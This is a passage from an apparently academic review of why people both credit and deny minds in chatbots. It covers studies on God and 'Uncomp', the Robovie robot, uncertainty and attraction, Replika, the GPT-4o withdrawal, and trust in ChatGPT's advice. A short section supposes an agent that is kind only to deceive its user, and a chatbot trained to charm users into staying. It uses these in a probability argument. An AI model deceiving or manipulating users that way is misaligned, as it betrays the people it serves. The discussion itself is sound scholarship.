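These findings may reflect self-flattery more than adaptability. Locke and Horowitz (1997), in *The Multifaceted Self Effect*, point out that the earlier lists contained almost only desirable traits, so anyone who chose "both" was claiming two virtues. They asked 96 students to describe themselves and an acquaintance using 30 pairs of traits, which ranged from "ambitious" and "easy-going" to "vain" and "insecure". The traits in each pair were about equally desirable. The students attributed more of the desirable traits to themselves than to the acquaintance,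 but not more of the undesirable ones.

If people judge AI systems the same way, a user who likes her assistant should readily call it both playful and dignified, but not both vain and insecure. But the participants in these studies were judging people, whom they knew to have minds. With a machine, one of the conflicting impressions is often that it has no mind. Researchers have proposed several explanations of how people hold inconsistent views of nonhuman agents.

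### Separate concepts for separate tasks

A person may have two concepts of the same agent and never compare them because she uses them for different tasks. Barrett and Keil (1996) tested this idea in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* by studying students' concepts of God. They asked the students, who belonged to several religions or none, to assume that God exists and answer according to their own idea of God. In a questionnaire, 17 of 18 students agreed that God can do several mental activities at once, and all who answered the question about sight agreed that God does not have to be near something to see it.

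The students also listened to eight short stories. In one, a boy trapped between rocks in a river prays for help while God is answering another prayer elsewhere. Before long, God pushes one of the rocks and frees him. Students were then asked whether the story had included certain statements, such as that God had just finished answering another prayer when he helped the boy. The story does not include this, and a student who thinks God can answer two prayers at once has no reason to add it.

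On average, students wrongly accepted 61 per cent of such statements, although they were right about 86 per cent of the ordinary facts in the stories. Nearly all the students had professed a God without these limits, so most of the errors must have come from them rather than from a separate group who believed in a limited God.

The wording of the stories might have led anyone to imagine a humanlike character. To check this, Barrett and Keil told 15 other students the same stories, but about Uncomp, an imaginary supercomputer in the year 4093. Uncomp consists of tiny disks that cover the whole Earth, has no central processor and can do many things at once. Only one student made a mistake in a quiz on this description, and the researchers corrected it. But when the students heard the stories, they judged only 49 per cent of the statements about Uncomp's limits correctly, compared with 39 per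 cent for God. Some recalled Uncomp moving from place to place, although they had answered in the quiz that it can't move.

Those students come closer to the strict definition of a contradictory attribution than anyone in the studies of AI systems described earlier, because the same person judged the same thing in the same respect, a few minutes apart. Barrett and Keil note a possible explanation, that the students changed their idea of Uncomp as they listened because it was so new to them.

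Poor memory does not explain the errors either. Barrett and Keil gave 81 more students printed copies of the stories and as much time as they wanted. They divided each student's accuracy on the statements about limits by her accuracy on ordinary facts. The average score was 0.62 for stories about God and 0.56 when students were told to think of God as radically different from a human. Students who read the stories with three invented beings in God's place, and could consult a description of those beings' powers, averaged 0.93. People can therefore read these stories without adding human limits, at least when they have time and a written reminder.

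In a final study, 13 students rewrote four of the stories in their own words, without being asked leading questions. Half of the 52 versions gave God new human limits, such as being unable to hear two birds over the noise of a jet.

Barrett and Keil conclude that people have at least two concepts of God, one for stating their beliefs and one for following events as they happen. They suggest that the second, humanlike concept is easier to use quickly. They also consider whether some people have only the humanlike concept and use theological language because a formal setting calls for it.

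If people think about AI in the same way, the user would call the agent "just a program" when explaining what it is, and say it is "trying to please me" when telling a colleague about her afternoon. She could do this even if she knew a great deal about language models, just as the students knew the facts and still imagined Uncomp moving.

### The character and the machine

On another account, people keep the two impressions apart by applying them to different things. In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) propose that people can know a social robot is a machine and still interact with it as if it were an agent because they treat it as a depiction of an agent, much as they treat a puppet. A child watching a puppet show can say without confusion that the crocodile is hungry and that it is made of felt, because the hunger belongs to the character and the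 felt to the puppet.

For a chatbot, this would mean that "it cares about me" is about the persona and "it doesn't care about anything" is about the network, as in the first section. Clark and Fischer also claim that people actually think this way.

The journal published the article with about thirty commentaries. In one of them, *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, Malle and Zhao (2023) object that Clark and Fischer sometimes claim that robots are mere depictions and sometimes that people think of them as depictions. The first claim is philosophical and the second psychological, and either could be true without the other. For example, a chatbot might have no feelings while its users believe that it does.

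Another commentary, *Who's there*, points out that people have limited social skills too, and argues that all social interaction involves depicting social roles, as when a waiter plays the part of a waiter. If so, depiction doesn't set robots apart from people, and something else must explain why people doubt that a robot has a mind but seldom doubt that a waiter does. Hortensius and Wiese (2023), in *A neurocognitive view on the depiction of social robots*, welcome the analysis of how people represent robots but think it needs evidence about the brain as well as behaviour.

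People also treat things as agents when nobody designed them to depict one. The students who said their computers had minds of their own were talking about ordinary computers. A general tendency to see minds in unpredictable things would explain their remarks, and it might also explain reactions to robots without appealing to depiction.

Clark and Fischer's reply, *On depicting social agents* (2023), covers anthropomorphism and the attribution of traits to robots, among other issues. Their proposal is about social robots, so it could be right even if people see minds in laptops for some other reason. Chatbots resemble social robots in that developers give many of them a name and a manner of speaking.

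### A category between person and thing

Alternatively, people may attribute both sets of traits to one thing because they think of it as neither a person nor an object. *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier study of online forums for owners of AIBO, a robot dog. In their posts, 75 per cent of members described AIBO as a technology and 60 per cent attributed mental states to it, so at least 35 per cent must have done both. One owner wrote that the technology had fascinated him at first, but that he now considered the robot part of his family.

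Kahn and colleagues studied 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 as they interacted with a humanoid robot named Robovie. The sessions took place in Seattle in 2007, according to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*. Each child spent 15 minutes with the robot, which showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. A hidden operator controlled the robot, but 81 per cent of the children later rejected the suggestion that somebody at a computer was doing so.

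Before the game was over, an experimenter told Robovie to go into a closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair and said it was afraid of the dark. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and put it in the closet anyway. A 50-minute interview followed.

| Judgement | Children who agreed (%) |
|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 79 |
| Robovie could be my friend | 77 |
| Robovie has feelings | 60 |
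| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 54 |
| Robovie should be paid for its work | 42 |
| Robovie should be allowed to vote | 33 |
| A person can't own Robovie | 14 |
| A person can't sell Robovie | 11 |

For comparison, 98 per cent said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet, and all of them said it would be fine to put a broom there. When Kahn and colleagues asked whether Robovie was alive, 14 per cent said yes and 48 per cent said no. The other 38 per cent wouldn't choose, and one of them called it "half living, half not".

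Kahn and colleagues speculate that robots like Robovie may belong to a new category. They compare asking whether Robovie is alive to asking whether an orange object is red or yellow. Both answers are partly right, but orange is a colour of its own.

Individual children also combined judgements that might seem to conflict. At least 40 per cent thought it wrong to put Robovie in the closet but did not deny that a person can own it, since 54 per cent thought the closet wrong and only 14 per cent denied ownership. Most people think about dogs this way, so the combination doesn't require a new category.

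The children gave a stranger combination of answers when the interviewers asked about a world with no humans, in which aliens find robots like Robovie. 63 per cent said it would be wrong for the aliens to sell the robots. Only 11 per cent had said that a person can't sell Robovie, so at least half the children objected to the aliens' sale without ruling out a human one. They may have thought the aliens would be selling something that wasn't theirs. The questions also differed, because "can a person sell it?" may be about what the law allows, while the question about aliens was whether the sale would be all right.

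Eight children gave Robovie high moral standing but attributed relatively little mental life to it. The averages in Ladak and colleagues' survey could not show whether any one person combined these views. The eight children may have had reasons for giving Robovie moral standing that don't depend on its feelings, such as fairness in the game.

The children may only have been pretending. Herbert Clark argued in 2008 that people engage with robots as they do with characters in a play. Kahn and colleagues reply that the children kept to their views through a long interview in which the interviewer sometimes challenged them. They also cite a study by Rachel Severson, who asked children whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel. Children admitted to pretending about a stuffed animal, but those who attributed social and moral qualities to the dinosaur were not pretending.

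This is good evidence against make-believe but weaker evidence against Clark and Fischer's proposal. A reader can call Sherlock Holmes clever without feeling that she is pretending, and "Does Robovie have feelings?" may likewise be a question about a character. The interviewers did not ask about the character and the machinery separately.

The 15-year-olds attributed less mental, social and moral standing to Robovie than the younger children did. Kahn and colleagues did not test adults, so we don't know whether adults would attribute even less. Robovie also pleaded for itself more fluently than any robot of the time could have without an operator.

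A new category can remove only some conflicts. "We own it" and "it can be wronged" seem incompatible if everything is either a person or a thing, but not if we allow something in between. But a user who believes that an AI system will tell the truth when asked a direct question, and also that it won't, contradicts herself whatever kind of thing she takes it to be.

### A hidden motive

A person can also reconcile conflicting traits by treating one as a means to the other. The user might decide that the agent is kind in order to deceive her. Asch and Zukier's participants reconciled strictness and kindness in a similar way, but they treated strictness as the means and kindness as the end. The user's explanation resolves the conflict partly because she no longer thinks that the agent is kind, only that it behaves kindly, and kind behaviour is compatible with bad intentions.

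Such an explanation can be true, since people do flatter each other for gain, and a company could train a chatbot to charm its users into staying. But unless the user says when the kindness will end, her explanation fits whatever the agent does. She can take kindness as hiding its motive and curtness as revealing it.

A small calculation shows what she gives up. Suppose she is 20 per cent confident that the agent is a schemer, and that a sincere agent would send a kind reply nine times out of ten. If a schemer would imitate a sincere agent perfectly, it would also be kind nine times out of ten. After a kind reply, her confidence should be:

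(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.2

Her view of the agent has not changed, and neither a curt reply nor a thousand more replies would change it. She therefore can't cite the agent's behaviour as evidence for her view.

Suspicious people often treat an agent's behaviour as evidence of a scheme, whether it is kind or curt. Suppose someone would become 30 per cent confident of a scheme after a kind reply, because it was so smooth, and 60 per cent confident after a curt one. If she expects a kind reply 90 per cent of the time, her average future credence is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 60 = 33 per cent. A coherent person's present credence equals that average, so if she already knows that any reply will make her more suspicious, she should be more suspicious before she reads it. Explaining the behaviour as part of a scheme reconciles her two impressions of the agent but leaves her credences incoherent.

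A more specific suspicion can be checked against the agent's behaviour. If she thinks the agent will be kind only until it has access to her bank account, what it does after that can count for or against her suspicion. Whether anyone can safely test such a suspicion is a question for oversight.

### Where the accounts disagree

The four accounts can all explain why one person says both "it cares" and "it doesn't care", but each gives a different cause for her switching between the two. Researchers could ask the same people about the same system twice, once while they retell a conversation with it and once while they answer general questions about it. Each time, the researchers would ask separately about the character in the conversation and the model that produces the text. Afterwards, they would show people their conflicting answers and ask them to explain the conflict.

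| Account | What should change the answer | What people should say about the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Separate concepts | The task | They hadn't noticed it, and they withdraw one answer |
| Depiction | Whether the question is about the character or the machine | Each answer was about a different thing |
| New category | Neither | Both answers are right, because it is neither a person nor an object |
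| Hidden motive | Neither | It only acts as if it cares, for reasons of its own |

The best evidence on the effect of the task comes from Barrett and Keil, and it favours separate concepts. Students described God in one way when stating their beliefs and in another when following a story. The 15 students who first answered five questions about what God can do judged 47 per cent of the statements about God's limits correctly, compared with 39 per cent for students who did not answer the questions first. This difference counts against the depiction account, which holds that students treated the God in the stories as a fictional character, distinct from the God they had described in the questionnaire. If they had, thinking about their own beliefs first should have made little difference to how they understood the stories.

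That improvement is modest. A similar exercise before the printed stories raised the average score from 0.62 to 0.77, but the difference was not statistically reliable. A reminder may also have led students to imagine the fictional character as more like the God they believe in, so the rival explanation remains possible.

Gulay and colleagues observed relational dissonance, in which people described AI as a tool but praised it in conversation. This fits both the separate-concepts and depiction accounts, and the researchers did not ask whether people were praising the character or the machine. The children who called Robovie half alive support the new-category account, but they were interviewed only once and asked only about "Robovie". Asch and Zukier's participants explained one trait as a means to another, which fits the hidden-motives account, but they were describing people rather than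 AI systems.

None of these experiments used a language model, and Uncomp, which came closest, was imaginary, so they don't show whether people who can explain how a language model works still attribute human limits to it when they follow a conversation. Researchers could test this by adapting the story about the boy in the river. Participants would learn that a chatbot answers thousands of people at once, pass a quiz on this, and read about a woman who asks it for urgent advice while it is helping somebody else. They would then say whether they had read that the chatbot finished helping the other person first.

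We also do not know whether users distinguish the persona from the network without being asked to, or whether those who suspect a hidden motive would accept any behaviour as evidence against it. One user might keep two concepts separate without noticing, while another might have a theory that explains everything the chatbot does. If they were asked only whether the chatbot cares, both could give the same pair of answers.

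## Why people form relationships with figures they cannot read

A user who can't decide whether a chatbot cares about her may still talk to it every evening. She may find it more attractive because she can't read it. Or the uncertainty may only hold her attention, so that she keeps coming back to try to work it out, whether or not she likes the chatbot. Or she may come for company and a friendly manner, and put up with the uncertainty much as people put up with not knowing what their friends really think.

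Suppose a developer gave a chatbot user a clear and accurate account of why the chatbot says what it does. If its opacity attracts her, she should like the chatbot less after reading the account. If the opacity only holds her attention, she should think about the chatbot less but might like it as much as before. If she merely tolerates the opacity, the account should change little unless it contains unwelcome news. Most of the relevant experiments concern strangers and possible dates, so they test these ideas only indirectly.

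### Whether people like a stranger more when they know less

Norton, Frost and Ariely (2007) argued in *Less is more* that learning more about others tends to make us like them less. They proposed that people assume a stranger resembles them until they find a difference, and then tend to see further differences in whatever they learn next. An opaque agent would be well placed to benefit from this initial projection because it gives the observer little evidence of difference.

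In one experiment, Norton and colleagues showed 76 people on a university campus four, six, eight or ten traits, then asked them how much they would like somebody with those traits. The traits were drawn at random from a list of 28 that included "ambitious", "polite" and "boring". People who saw more traits tended to expect to like the person less, with a correlation of −0.23, so the number of traits accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in liking. With so few participants, the estimate was imprecise, and the data were compatible with any correlation from −0.43 to almost zero.

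In *Does learning more about others impact liking them?*, Horsham, Haydock-Symonds and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 801 students in the United States. It was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before data collection. The correlation was close to zero (the article gives it as 0.01 in one place and −0.03 in another), although the sample was large enough that a correlation half as strong as the original would very likely have shown up. Students liked a person with four known traits more than one with eight, but they did not reliably prefer four traits to ten, as they should have if each additional trait made a person less likeable.

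When asked about meeting somebody for the first time, 648 of the same 801 students said that they tend to like a person more when they know more about them. Norton and colleagues had also found this belief, but concluded that people tend to like someone less as they learn more. In the new data, the belief was wrong because the amount people knew made no consistent difference to how much they liked someone.

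The replication also tested the explanation based on similarity. Liking a person was strongly linked to seeing them as similar to oneself, but a longer list of traits did not make the person seem any less similar. Horsham and colleagues then looked at participants who first saw a trait they did not share. By the fifth trait, these participants' ratings of the person had risen by about two points out of ten for similarity and about one point for liking. After that, neither rating changed reliably. The early rise may reflect how the researchers chose this group, since anyone who starts with a mismatch and then sees traits drawn at random will probably find some that match. Even so, if one difference led people to see more, the similarity ratings should have fallen.

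### The dispute over live interaction

Other psychologists had objected to the original claim long before the replication. In *In Live Interaction, Does Familiarity Promote Attraction or Contempt?* (2011), Reis, Maniaci and colleagues defended two experiments in which strangers talked to each other. In one, they discussed set topics face to face, and in the other, they chatted online about whatever they wanted. In both experiments, people who became more familiar with each other liked each other more.

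Reis and colleagues suggest that a list of adjectives makes people act as judges, whereas a conversation gives them the shared goal of keeping it pleasant. They acknowledge that they did not test this explanation. They also criticise Norton and colleagues' evidence from online daters, who gave their opinions either before or after a date. The "after" group had returned to the website to look for somebody else, so it probably left out people whose dates had gone well.

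Another of their objections concerns the list of traits, which was mostly positive but included a few less appealing ones. They name "boring", "individualistic" and "stubborn". If those were the only three among the 28, the chance that a random list contains at least one of them would be:

four traits: 1 − (24 × 23 × 22) / (28 × 27 × 26) = 38 per cent

ten traits: 1 − (18 × 17 × 16) / (28 × 27 × 26) = 75 per cent

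Negative traits tend to influence impressions more than positive ones do, so longer lists could lower liking even if ambiguity had no appeal. But Horsham and colleagues drew from the same 28 traits and found no decline, so the greater influence of negative traits probably doesn't explain the original result, and chance is a simpler explanation.

In 2013, Ullrich and three colleagues repeated the trait-list experiment and found no link between information and liking. Norton, Frost and Ariely (2013) replied in *Less is often more, but not always* with their own replication and with examples from friendship, marriage and politics. They connected the disagreement to an older one about whether an impression of a person is roughly the sum of separate traits or whether, as Asch believed, the traits alter each other's meaning. They conceded that more information sometimes leads to more liking, and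 called for research into when it does.

A chatbot is much more like the partner in an online chat than a list of adjectives. If the findings of Reis and colleagues carry over, people should come to like a chatbot more as they talk to it. But they can become familiar with it without being able to read it. After thousands of messages, a user can know its jokes and habits but have learned nothing about the network that produces them. The experiments on both sides varied how many facts people had or how long they talked, but none varied whether people could check another person's reasons.

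The studies of machines described earlier come closer to doing so, and they count against the idea that opacity is attractive. In Waytz and colleagues' study, people found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive than the predictable ones, and Inie's respondents cited opacity as a reason for distrust.

### Uncertainty about being liked

There is better evidence that one kind of uncertainty can attract people, at least briefly. In *He Loves Me, He Loves Me Not* (Whitchurch, Wilson and Gilbert, 2010), 47 female students looked at the Facebook profiles of four men who had supposedly seen theirs. The researchers told some of the women that these men had liked them best, others that the men had given them average ratings, and a third group that it could be either. The men were fictitious, and all the women saw the same four profiles.

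| What the women believed | Attraction to the men (standardised) | How often they thought about the men (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| The men liked them best | 0.12 | 3.56 |
| The men liked them an average amount | −0.62 | 4.63 |
| Either could be true | 0.57 | 5.07 |

The uncertain women were more attracted to the men than were the women who knew that they were the favourites. If the uncertain women had averaged the two possibilities, their attraction would have been about −0.25. Whitchurch and colleagues suggest that we stop thinking about good news once we have explained it, but keep thinking about an open question. A woman who notices that she keeps thinking about a man may then conclude that she likes him. Whitchurch's doctoral dissertation, *When Honesty Isn't the Best Policy*, tests the same chain from uncertainty to thoughts to attraction.

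The evidence for that chain is thin. The uncertain women reported thinking about the men more often than the favourites did, but the link between these thoughts and attraction did not reach statistical significance, and the researchers call this part of their evidence tentative. The women who believed they were average thought about the men nearly as often as the uncertain women, yet were the least attracted. So thinking about someone often can't be enough to produce attraction, and uncertainty may hold attention without making the person more appealing.

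Later studies disagree about whether uncertainty attracts people at all:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Montoya and colleagues, study 1 | People whose interest was certain or uncertain | Participants liked those with certain interest more |
| Montoya and colleagues, study 2 | Uncertain interest or a control condition | Uncertainty increased attraction |
| Birnbaum, studies 1 to 4 | Online chat partners with clear or unclear intentions | Uncertainty generally made partners less desirable |
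| Birnbaum, studies 5 and 6 | Couples who felt more or less certain of each other | Less certainty went with less desire |
| McCord | Profiles with known or unknown interest | No reliable difference |

In *Further Exploring the Relation Between Uncertainty and Attraction*, Montoya, Faiella and colleagues (2015) tested opposing predictions about whether uncertainty increases or decreases attraction, and obtained one result in each direction. In the study where uncertainty increased attraction, they found that a desire to reduce the uncertainty accounted for the increase. This fits the idea that opacity holds attention, since people wanted to find out the answer.

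Birnbaum (2018), in *Does uncertainty about a partner's romantic interest spice up relationships?*, describes six studies that her team published as *Are you into me?* (2018). In the first, participants chatted online with a stranger who was working for the researchers. The researchers then told them either that a last message from the stranger was waiting or that there was none. Those told they had a message found the stranger more desirable and were more interested in meeting again. In the last study, both members of each couple kept a diary for 42 days, and those who felt less certain of the relationship also felt less desire for their partner. Harry Reis, who took part in this research and in the dispute over familiarity, told the University of Rochester that people may distance themselves from a partner who might reject them to avoid being hurt.

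These results may differ from those of the Facebook study because here the uncertainty came with bad news. A missing message leaves a person unsure, but it also suggests low interest. In another of the chat studies, participants in the uncertain group asked to meet again and were told "No, because I have a class", while those in the other group were told "Yes". For the women in the Facebook study, the worst possibility was that an attractive man thought them average. Consistent with this, Birnbaum reports that uncertainty did no harm when the stranger had already shown interest by calling the participant "a nice distraction to a dull day".

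The closest thing to a replication of the Facebook study is a master's thesis, *Playing Hard to Get* (McCord, 2017). McCord asked 63 men and women to rate people on an imitation of the dating app Tinder and measured the participants' pupil size as a sign of arousal. Uncertainty affected neither the ratings nor pupil size. A study this small could easily have missed a modest effect, and its design differed from the original, so it weakens the case for uncertainty without refuting it.

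Chatbots also raise a different kind of uncertainty. The women in the Facebook study assumed that each man had an opinion of them and wondered what it was. A chatbot usually expresses approval openly, but its user can't tell whether it actually likes her, a doubt that none of these experiments created.

### Curiosity and withheld motives

Horsham and colleagues also tested whether people are curious about those they know little about. Participants rated how curious they would be about a person with the listed traits. Curiosity correlated with liking at 0.66 but had almost no correlation with the number of traits, and people were no more curious when given four adjectives than when given ten.

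The link between curiosity and liking is hard to interpret. People may like whoever makes them curious, or become curious about whoever they already like. Participants also answered the two questions one after the other on similar scales, which can raise a correlation. The result does count against the idea that curiosity simply grows with the amount we don't know. Horsham and colleagues suggest curiosity may depend on whether the information is relevant or interesting. Someone who reads four adjectives about a stranger still knows almost nothing about them, but has no particular question in mind.

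In *Will in the World* (2004), the literary scholar Stephen Greenblatt argues that Shakespeare made his characters deeper by removing the motives that his sources had supplied, a technique Greenblatt calls "strategic opacity". In the older versions of the Hamlet story, everybody knows that the uncle killed the king, and the young prince pretends to be mad so that his uncle will think him harmless. Shakespeare made the murder a secret, so his Hamlet has no obvious need to seem mad, and his behaviour only makes his uncle suspicious. The villain in the Italian source for *Othello* acts out of rejected love for the heroine, but Shakespeare's Iago gives several weak reasons for his hatred and finally refuses to explain himself.

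This argument comes from literary criticism and is based on comparing the plays with their sources. Shakespeare changed much else, including the language, so the comparison can't show that the missing motive is why audiences are fascinated. Researchers could test this by restoring the motive in a short scene, giving some readers that version and others the original, and asking both groups the next day how much they had thought about the character.

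Even if Greenblatt is right, the effect depends on how much the audience knows. Hamlet talks about his thoughts at length, so the missing motive stands out. The assistant that nostalgebraist describes in *the void* is different because its developers left most of its character undecided. A user may wonder what the assistant wants, but there may never have been an answer to leave out, and its other remarks may not help her work one out.

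An essay in the journal Glass Bead gives nearly the opposite account of why interfaces appeal to people. It argues that designers make computer systems seem open and neutral, and that users then imagine a mind in them with a person's ethics and integrity. On this view, people respond to a simulated feeling of access to the machine's mind and don't experience the system as a mystery. The essay offers no measurements, and its illustrations include Apple's Siri and animated emoji rather than current chatbots. But unlike the other accounts, it raises the possibility that users believe they understand a chatbot and don't notice its opacity, in which case they can be neither attracted by that opacity nor patient with it.

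### Company from a distance

The third factor in Epley and colleagues' theory of anthropomorphism is the wish for company, which should lead lonely people to see more humanlike traits in things that can serve as companions. In a small survey Epley and three colleagues published in 2008, lonelier people did see more of these traits in gadgets. If loneliness drives the attachment, the gadget needs to be available and seem enough like a person, but it doesn't need to be mysterious.

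People also form attachments to figures who don't know they exist. In *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction* (1956), Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described the relationships audiences form with radio and television hosts. The host speaks to the camera as if to a friend, and over the months viewers come to feel that they know him. Horton and Wohl called this "intimacy at a distance". The relationship is one-sided, because the host controls it and can't respond to any particular viewer.

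Viewers can't check what the host is like in private, but Horton and Wohl explained his appeal by other qualities, above all his dependability. He appears at the same time each week with the same manner, so viewers can build him into their routine. Horton and Wohl's essay is based on observations rather than measurements, but it describes people who enjoy a figure because he is predictable and who seldom think about what they can't see.

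Unlike a television host, a chatbot replies to the person talking to it. Joseph Weizenbaum saw how much difference this could make after he wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary exchanged a few messages with the program and then asked him to leave the room. She wanted privacy even though she had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew that it was only a program.

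Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because people accept that a therapist may know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist replies, "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the reply has a purpose. Opacity made ELIZA's ignorance look like professional reserve, and users supplied the purpose themselves. This kept them from being disappointed, but they used ELIZA because something seemed to be listening to them.

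In *Alone Together* (2011), the sociologist Sherry Turkle recounts observing MIT students who used ELIZA in the 1970s. Many understood the program's limits and still wanted to confide in it. Some phrased their messages so that it could reply sensibly, which helped keep up the impression that it understood them. They had to know roughly how the program worked to do this, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were drawn to a mystery.

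These are anecdotes about a small and unusual group of people. Still, together they suggest that none of the likely causes is necessary for a relationship to form. Viewers become attached to television hosts who don't respond to them individually. ELIZA had no long-established character when Weizenbaum's secretary began confiding in it, and anyone who asked could have learned how it worked.

### Closeness to a similar personality

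To find out what draws people to a chatbot, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues ran three experiments in which they changed only its manner (*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, 2026). Participants knew they were talking to an AI system. Each chatted with two versions of the same language model and then rated both on six statements, such as "I enjoyed our conversation" and "I felt that they understood me". The researchers call the average of these ratings affiliation.

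In the first experiment, one version wrote like an anxious person and the other like a calm one. Most people preferred the calm version, but the more anxious participants were, the closer they felt to the anxious version (a correlation of 0.30). Their anxiety made no reliable difference to how close they felt to the calm one. In the second experiment, more extroverted participants likewise felt closer to an extroverted version (0.28), while extroversion was unrelated to how close they felt to an introverted one (0.02).

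For the third experiment, Castiello and colleagues gave 100 people a personality questionnaire and used the answers to write instructions for two versions of the model, one that matched the participant's personality and one that inverted it. A participant who scored 1 for agreeableness and −1 for neuroticism, on scales from −2 to 2, would meet one version with the same scores and another that scored −1 and 1. Sixty-four per cent of participants felt closer to the version that matched them. The overall difference in closeness was a little over half a standard deviation, and the preference was stronger among people whose two versions differed more.

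Both versions ran on the same network and were equally opaque to participants, so a difference in opacity can't explain why participants felt closer to one of them. The result also fits the strong link between similarity and liking that Horsham and colleagues found. A system that mirrors its user can supply the resemblance that Norton and colleagues thought people had to imagine, and it can do so without hiding anything.

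Similarity may not be the whole explanation. The opposite of an agreeable, calm person is a disagreeable, nervous one, who would be tiresome company for anyone. The mirroring version wrote more positive messages and fewer negative ones, and these differences were larger than the difference in affiliation. Agreeable and extroverted people most clearly preferred their mirror images, which would have been the most pleasant to talk to. But pleasantness can't easily explain why anxious people felt closer to an anxious chatbot in the first experiment, so similarity probably plays some part.

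The measure of affiliation also favours similarity, because two of its six statements are about whether the chatbot was similar to or different from the participant. A version that mirrors participants should score higher on those two even if they don't enjoy its company more. And the conversations were short, at 24 turns each in the third experiment, so they can't show whether people who talk to a chatbot for months want it to resemble them or would rather it stayed as it was.

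### Companion chatbots and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

Companies now sell chatbots for this kind of long relationship. One of the best known is Replika, an app in which each user names and talks to their own companion. For *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Linnea Laestadius and four colleagues analysed 582 Reddit posts written by Replika users between 2017 and 2021. Some users had become emotionally dependent on their companion in ways that resembled unhealthy relationships between people. They felt that it had its own needs and emotions, and that they had a duty to attend to them.

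A user who feels obliged to comfort a program is acting on a belief about what it feels, which goes beyond enjoying its pleasant manner. The companion's opacity may matter here because she can't check that belief. If she could see that nothing in the system corresponded to loneliness, she might stop feeling guilty about leaving it alone. The posts can't show how common such feelings are, since the researchers were looking for harm to mental health and people who post about a companion are probably more attached to it than most users. The posts also don't suggest that users liked being unable to tell what a companion felt, and for those who worried about its needs, not knowing seems to have been part of the burden.

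Something closer to a natural experiment occurred in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that they had lost a friend or a creative partner, and described the new model as colder. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. When it withdrew the model again in February 2026, OpenAI explained that it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers wanted more time to adapt their work and preferred its warmth and conversational style. By then, according to the company, only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day.

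GPT-5 was at least as opaque to users as GPT-4o, and they knew it less well. If people were attracted by what they didn't know, GPT-5 should have attracted them more. GPT-5 also answered every message, so the protesters can't have been missing responsiveness in the basic sense of getting a reply. The manner of the replies had changed, and many of the protesters complained about that.

But other things changed when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI acknowledged that a technical fault had made GPT-5 seem less capable on its first day, and users had no say in the switch. In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026), Huiqian Lai examined 1,482 social media posts from the protest and found that some people depended on GPT-4o for their work, while others were attached to it as a companion. She also found that the loss of choice helped turn private grievances into a collective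 campaign. Someone who relies on a tool for work may fight to keep it without feeling any affection for it.

Manner and responsiveness are also hard to separate in a chatbot. When users call GPT-4o warm, they may mean its general tone, which was much the same for everybody, or how it responded to what they had just told it. A new model could copy the tone without the responsiveness. The expectation loop makes the two even harder to separate, because a user may attribute to the model's character what was partly a response to her own affectionate messages.

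None of the protests show that users valued opacity, but opacity may have made possible something they did value. A user who can't inspect the model can believe that its warmth is meant for her. Researchers could test this by offering two versions of a companion with the same manner and memory of past conversations, one of which would also explain truthfully, whenever asked, why it had given a compliment. Users who came for the manner should stay with either version. Those who needed to be able to believe in its affection might ask once, then leave or stop asking.

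## What conflicting attributions do to trust and reliance

A person can like a chatbot without believing its answers, and can depend on one she dislikes. The user with the accounts may tell a colleague that her agent makes things up, then file its figures unchecked because it is late in the day. A researcher who asks her whether she trusts the agent will reach a different conclusion from one who watches what she does with the figures.

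Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system. Reliance is how much they act on its output, for example by changing their own answer to match it. Calibrated trust is reliance that rises and falls with the system's reliability on the task at hand, so researchers can't measure it without knowing how often the system is right. A person who accepts every answer is well calibrated if the system never errs, but badly calibrated if it errs half the time.

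### Intelligence, experience and advice

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) measured stated trust and reliance in the same people. They asked 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could switch to it. The advice actually came from earlier quiz-takers, which let the researchers control its accuracy. Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness and on 20 other capacities, ten related to intelligence (such as memory and planning) and ten related to experience (such as fear and happiness).

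When the advice conflicted with their own answer, participants switched 58 per cent of the time. Those who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched more often. Among people who attributed almost no experience to it, those who rated its intelligence ten points higher switched about three percentage points more often. Participants who attributed more experience to it switched less often, though this link was weaker. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a system with emotions may seem volatile or biased, but they did not test this.

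People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they switched slightly less often (−0.10). A questionnaire alone would have suggested that seeing consciousness in a chatbot makes people depend on it. When the question was specifically about ChatGPT's advice on this quiz, stated trust did correlate with switching (0.58). Few participants saw much consciousness in ChatGPT. Although 57 per cent allowed some possibility of it, half the sample gave a rating of 6 or lower.

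These are correlations, so enthusiasm for technology may lead people both to rate ChatGPT as more intelligent and to follow its advice. The quiz was about facts, and Colombatto and colleagues note that attributing feelings to ChatGPT may matter more when people want relationship advice.

The experiment also can't show whether people relied on the advice too much. Participants were right 62.7 per cent of the time before seeing the advice, and the advice was right 62.5 per cent of the time. Each question had only two possible answers, so when a participant and the advice disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Because their accuracy was nearly equal, each must have been right in about half the disagreements, so how often people switched made almost no difference to their scores. Accuracy after switching was 63.1 per cent.

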